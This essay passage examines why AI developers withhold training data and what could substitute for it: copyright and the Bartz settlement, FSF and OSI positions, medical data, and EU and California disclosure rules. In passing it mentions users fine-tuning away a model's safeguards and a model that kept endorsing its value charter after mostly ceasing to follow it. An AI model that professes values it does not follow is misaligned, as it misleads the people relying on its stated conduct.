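If the cost of training a model of a given quality fell to a tenth, the $480,000 run would cost $48,000, which a university department might be able to afford. The $10 fine-tuning run would cost $1, which would barely change who could afford it. Cheaper training therefore weakens the objection that the right to retrain means little because few people can afford to use it, and makes a full release published today more useful over time.

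The falling cost of training helps much less with the newest models, because developers can spend their own savings on training larger ones. It also gives defenders of weights-only releases a new argument. If a group of universities can afford to train a good model on public data, it needs any one company's private data less. But the library couldn't learn from the universities' model where its present assistant's values came from, and by switching it would lose whatever the present assistant does better.

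## Why is training data withheld, and what could stand in for it?

Libraries that pool their money to retrain a model still need its training data, and most developers don't release it. Some have no right to share it, or would expose people's private lives by doing so. Others worry about misuse or don't want to help competitors. The legal reasons are much stronger for the books and web pages used in pretraining than for the post-training examples, which are often more useful for tracing where a model's values came from.

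### Copyright and the Bartz settlement

A developer can have the right to train a model on a book without having the right to distribute the book. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in Bartz v. Anthropic. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had bought and scanned millions of others. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's consent, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. A company that bought every book it trained on would comply with this ruling but still couldn't publish its dataset.

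The possible penalties are another reason for secrecy. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic could have owed from $362 million to $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the case. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reported that it settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By early September, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) had recorded three appeals, two from law firms over fees and one from a claimant who objected to the terms.

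A developer who publishes a full list of the books it trained on gives every copyright owner of those books evidence for a similar claim. This explains the secrecy but hardly justifies it, since secrecy most protects the developers who broke the law. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a better argument, which applies to honest developers. A text may be in the public domain in one country and still in copyright in another, so a developer can be confident of its own right to use the text without being able to promise the same right to everyone who downloads it.

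The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, and any copies, within 30 days of the final judgment. After that, nobody will be able to search those files for the origin of a model's values. Anyone can still search the settlement's list of works. The list gives an unusual view of what one company collected, but it doesn't show which books were used to train which models.

### The Free Software Foundation's response

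One of the books was *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Richard Stallman. The Free Software Foundation holds a copyright in it and received a notice about the settlement, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*. Its licence lets anyone use the book for any purpose without paying.

The Foundation published its response in March 2026, and Slashdot reproduced much of it. The Foundation described itself as a small organisation that has to pick its battles, and it did not sue. But if it ever joined a case like Bartz and found that someone had violated its licence, it said, "we would certainly request user freedom as compensation", meaning that every user would get the complete training inputs, along with the model, the training settings and the source code. It urged other developers who train on large amounts of downloaded data to do the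 same without a lawsuit. Boing Boing considers it an open question whether any court would order such a remedy.

A bigger difficulty is that the Foundation can give permission only for its own book. The complete training inputs would include other people's books, which Anthropic has no right to share. Authors who sued a company for copying their novels are unlikely to want it to send copies to millions of users. In practice, a developer could meet the Foundation's request only by training a new model on data it is free to share. The request therefore makes more sense as a standard for future models than as a remedy for existing ones.

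### Private data and medical records

OSI's answer to these legal problems is to ask for different things depending on what the law allows. It divides training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays online | Say exactly where to find it |
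| Obtainable | Get it from someone else, perhaps for a fee | Say exactly where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nothing directly | Describe it in detail |

OSI's main example of unshareable data is medical records. OSI also mentions Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect under rules of their own that don't fit with open licences. The description of unshareable data should be detailed enough that, for example, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

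That would help the second hospital train a similar model, but it might not help anyone understand the original's values. Suppose doctors at the first hospital tended to doubt certain patients' reports of pain, and the model picked up this bias from their notes. The second hospital could follow the description perfectly and never find out, because its own doctors wrote different notes.

None of the four classes clearly covers data that a developer could legally publish but prefers to withhold, such as the contractor's answers about immigration.

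The Free Software Foundation accepts that a developer can have a valid moral reason to withhold medical data, but it would still call a system trained on that data nonfree. The foundation adds, in a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, that using such a system "could be ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software components would still have to be free.

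A defender of OSI's position in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* took this as an admission that something can lack freedom and still be acceptable, which is close to OSI's own view. OSI and the Free Software Foundation mainly disagree about what to call the hospital's model, and the Foundation thinks the name affects what people build. In a 2025 conference talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, the Foundation's staff argued that a strict standard encourages developers to look for ways to protect privacy without withholding data, whereas an exception makes it easy for them not to look.

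They also compared these systems to free programs written in Java before a free version of Java existed. The Foundation called those programs "trapped" because people could change them but needed nonfree software to run them. Sun, the company behind Java, largely fixed that when it began releasing its Java software under a free licence in 2006. A hospital can't release its patients' records in the same way, so a system trained on them could stay trapped permanently.

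The staff gave one reason directly related to values for insisting on the data: as far as they knew, further training can't remove a bias that a model has already learned. They were right to also list this as an open question, because later fine-tuning experiments have changed models' stances a great deal, though not always reliably.

### Competition and misuse

Competition is probably the main reason companies keep post-training data private. A company that pays experts to write and rank thousands of answers doesn't want a rival to download them for free, especially if it has already given away the weights. This interest is legitimate, but it conflicts with users' control more directly than copyright does, because the preference pairs a rival would most like to copy are also the ones users would most like to read. A company could reduce the conflict by publishing the pairs a year or so later,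 when they would be worth less to a rival but still useful to people running the old model.

Misuse is a weaker reason to withhold training data once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes risks such as users removing a model's safeguards where the developer can't see them. These risks come from publishing the weights, and publishing the training data too would add little to most of them. For example, someone who can fine-tune away a model's refusals has little use for a collection of prompts that trick it into harmful answers.

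Some data is harmful in itself. An audience member at the Foundation's talk gave the example of a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which has to learn from such images. The staff had no answer ready and called it a difficult question. But a developer can withhold such material and publish the rest, so it doesn't justify withholding a whole dataset of web text and conversations.

### Would a data requirement leave only a niche?

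OSI argues that requiring developers to release all their training data would limit open-source AI to models trained only on open data. It expects this niche to be tiny, even compared with the niche for open-source software.

If "open data" means text that its owners have licensed for anyone to reuse, the evidence mostly supports OSI. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the Common Pile, their collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. The models did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, both from 2023. That was better than many people expected from such restricted data, but far behind the best open-weight models of 2026.

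If "open data" means any data the developer has published for download, the niche is much larger and includes OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages. OLMo 3 came close to an open-weight model of similar size, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably much further ahead, since it has about 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. Published web text is also legally riskier than openly licensed text, because most of the people who wrote it never agreed to let anyone redistribute it.

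OSI's own definition already makes open-source AI a niche that excludes the strongest downloadable models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and other models released as weights alone don't meet it. OSI evidently thinks a standard can be worth having even if the best models fail it, and the Foundation could defend a stricter standard on the same grounds.

The niche argument is strongest for medicine, where requiring developers to publish everything might exclude every useful model. It is weaker for a general assistant. A library doesn't need the most capable model to explain both sides of the immigration debate, and it might reasonably accept a somewhat less capable one if it could search the model's training data.

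### What disclosure laws tell users

If the library keeps its present assistant and the developer won't publish the training data, several things could partly substitute for the data, including the public summaries that the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require.

| Substitute | What users could learn about values | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of the data | Which sources might have shaped the model | Build a similar dataset, if they can afford to train on it |
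| EU public summary | The main websites and public datasets, and some of the models that wrote training text | Decide what to test |
| California's AB 2013 | The general kinds and sources of data | Compare developers |
| Statement of intended values | What the developer was aiming for | Tell a fault from a deliberate choice |
| Post-training data | The examples and preferences themselves | Remove or correct them and retrain |
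| Outside inspection | Answers to the inspector's questions | Rely on somebody else's judgement |

The EU's rules are the most detailed. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much text each supplied. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. Developers must also describe any data they collected from their own users.

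This could give the library some clues about what to test. The library could see which newspapers were among the main sources and count how many lean left or right, as Ceron and colleagues did with public datasets. It could also learn whether another company's model wrote some of the training text, because developers have to name such models if they are on the market. If that model was known to lean one way on immigration, the library would have good reason to test for the same lean.

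But to protect trade secrets, the Commission left out much of what the library would need. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. They have to name private datasets from third parties only if the public already knows about them. A contractor's 10,000 answers about politics might therefore appear as one vague sentence. A list of websites can also miss slanted text that has spread elsewhere. Most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found had spread in this way.

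The Commission recommends that developers also tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. This is voluntary, and a copyright owner could probably show such an interest more easily than a library checking for political bias could.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it won't check whether the training data included a particular work.

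California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, covering such things as the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. They don't have to list the websites the data came from. The law also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning, and it counts local government agencies as developers. A public library in California that retrained its assistant might therefore have to publish a summary of the balanced answers it used as training data.

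### How the EU treats open-source models

The AI Act gives open-source models lighter duties, but it defines open source much more loosely than OSI does. The developer has to use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data or training code. inno3's *Open source and AI* points out that this definition guarantees neither access to the data nor any practical way to replicate the model. A release of final weights can therefore count as open source under European law while failing OSI's definition.

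Under the exemption, open-source developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build the model into their own products. They still have to publish the summary of training content. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the exemption applies only if the developer doesn't make money from the model.

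The technical documentation would often contain better clues about a model's values than the public summary, since it has to cover how the developer selected and filtered the data. But it goes only to regulators, who must keep it confidential, and because of the exemption, even regulators don't get it for many open-weight models.

Developers lose the exemption if their model presents what the law calls systemic risk, which can apply to any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the larger Apertus 1.5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. The largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵. European regulators can therefore demand more information about the most powerful open-weight models than about smaller ones, but users get the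 same kind of summary for both.

### Statements of intended values

A developer can also publish the values it was trying to give the model, as Anthropic did with its constitution for Claude and the Apertus team did with its charter. If the library's assistant refuses to say whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, the staff could check such a document to see whether the developer intended the refusal. They couldn't learn that from a list of websites, and they might not be able to tell even from the full training data.

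Such a document is weak evidence of how the model behaves. The model Baines and colleagues trained still endorsed its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it. A developer also has no reason to write down a slant it didn't notice, such as the contractor's.

What users can do with the document depends on what else they have. Someone who dislikes a line in the Apertus charter can rewrite it and retrain the smaller model to follow the new version. If the line is in Claude's constitution, they can complain to Anthropic or use a different model.

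### Inspection by outsiders

A developer that can't publish its data could let a university or a specialist auditor examine it privately. This is the only substitute that would let outsiders read the hospital's original notes, so it could reveal the doctors' doubts about pain, which a description would miss.

Users would have to trust the inspectors, who decide which questions to ask and may have agreed to let the developer check their report before publication. The inspectors also need to know that the developer has shown them the real data, and the methods for proving this are still new. If the inspectors reported finding no political bias, the library couldn't look at the training examples and decide whether it agreed.

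A more specific report would be much more useful. Suppose the inspectors found that one contractor had written most of the fine-tuning answers on immigration, policing and welfare, and that these leaned heavily to one side. Because the library has the weights, it could test its assistant on all three subjects and retrain it on new answers for each. A customer with only API access might learn the same facts but have to wait for the developer to act. Even second-hand information is therefore more useful to users of open-weight models than to users of closed ones.

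### Releasing only the post-training data

Of these substitutes, only post-training data contains the material developers edit to change a model's behaviour. The library could read the contractor's answers, see what else the same person wrote, and delete or rewrite whatever it disagreed with. If the developer had also released the base weights, the library could repeat the fine-tuning without those answers, which takes little compute for a small model.

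The legal obstacles are smaller too. Developers often own the answers they commission, or can ask for the right to publish them when they hire the writers. Conversations with real users are harder to publish because people reveal private details to chatbots, but the developer could describe those conversations instead of releasing them. Ai2 published its data for Tulu-3 even though Meta kept the data for the underlying Llama model private.

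However, reading the fine-tuning examples in the library wouldn't explain what the model learned earlier, such as the political stances that OLMo 3 already had before post-training. For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, users would also need the reward code and the instructions to graders.

A developer could fill much of this gap by publishing the post-training material and letting outside inspectors search the pretraining data at users' request. The library could choose what to ask, such as how many documents about immigrants and crime the dataset contains and which websites they came from, though it would still rely on the inspectors for the answers.
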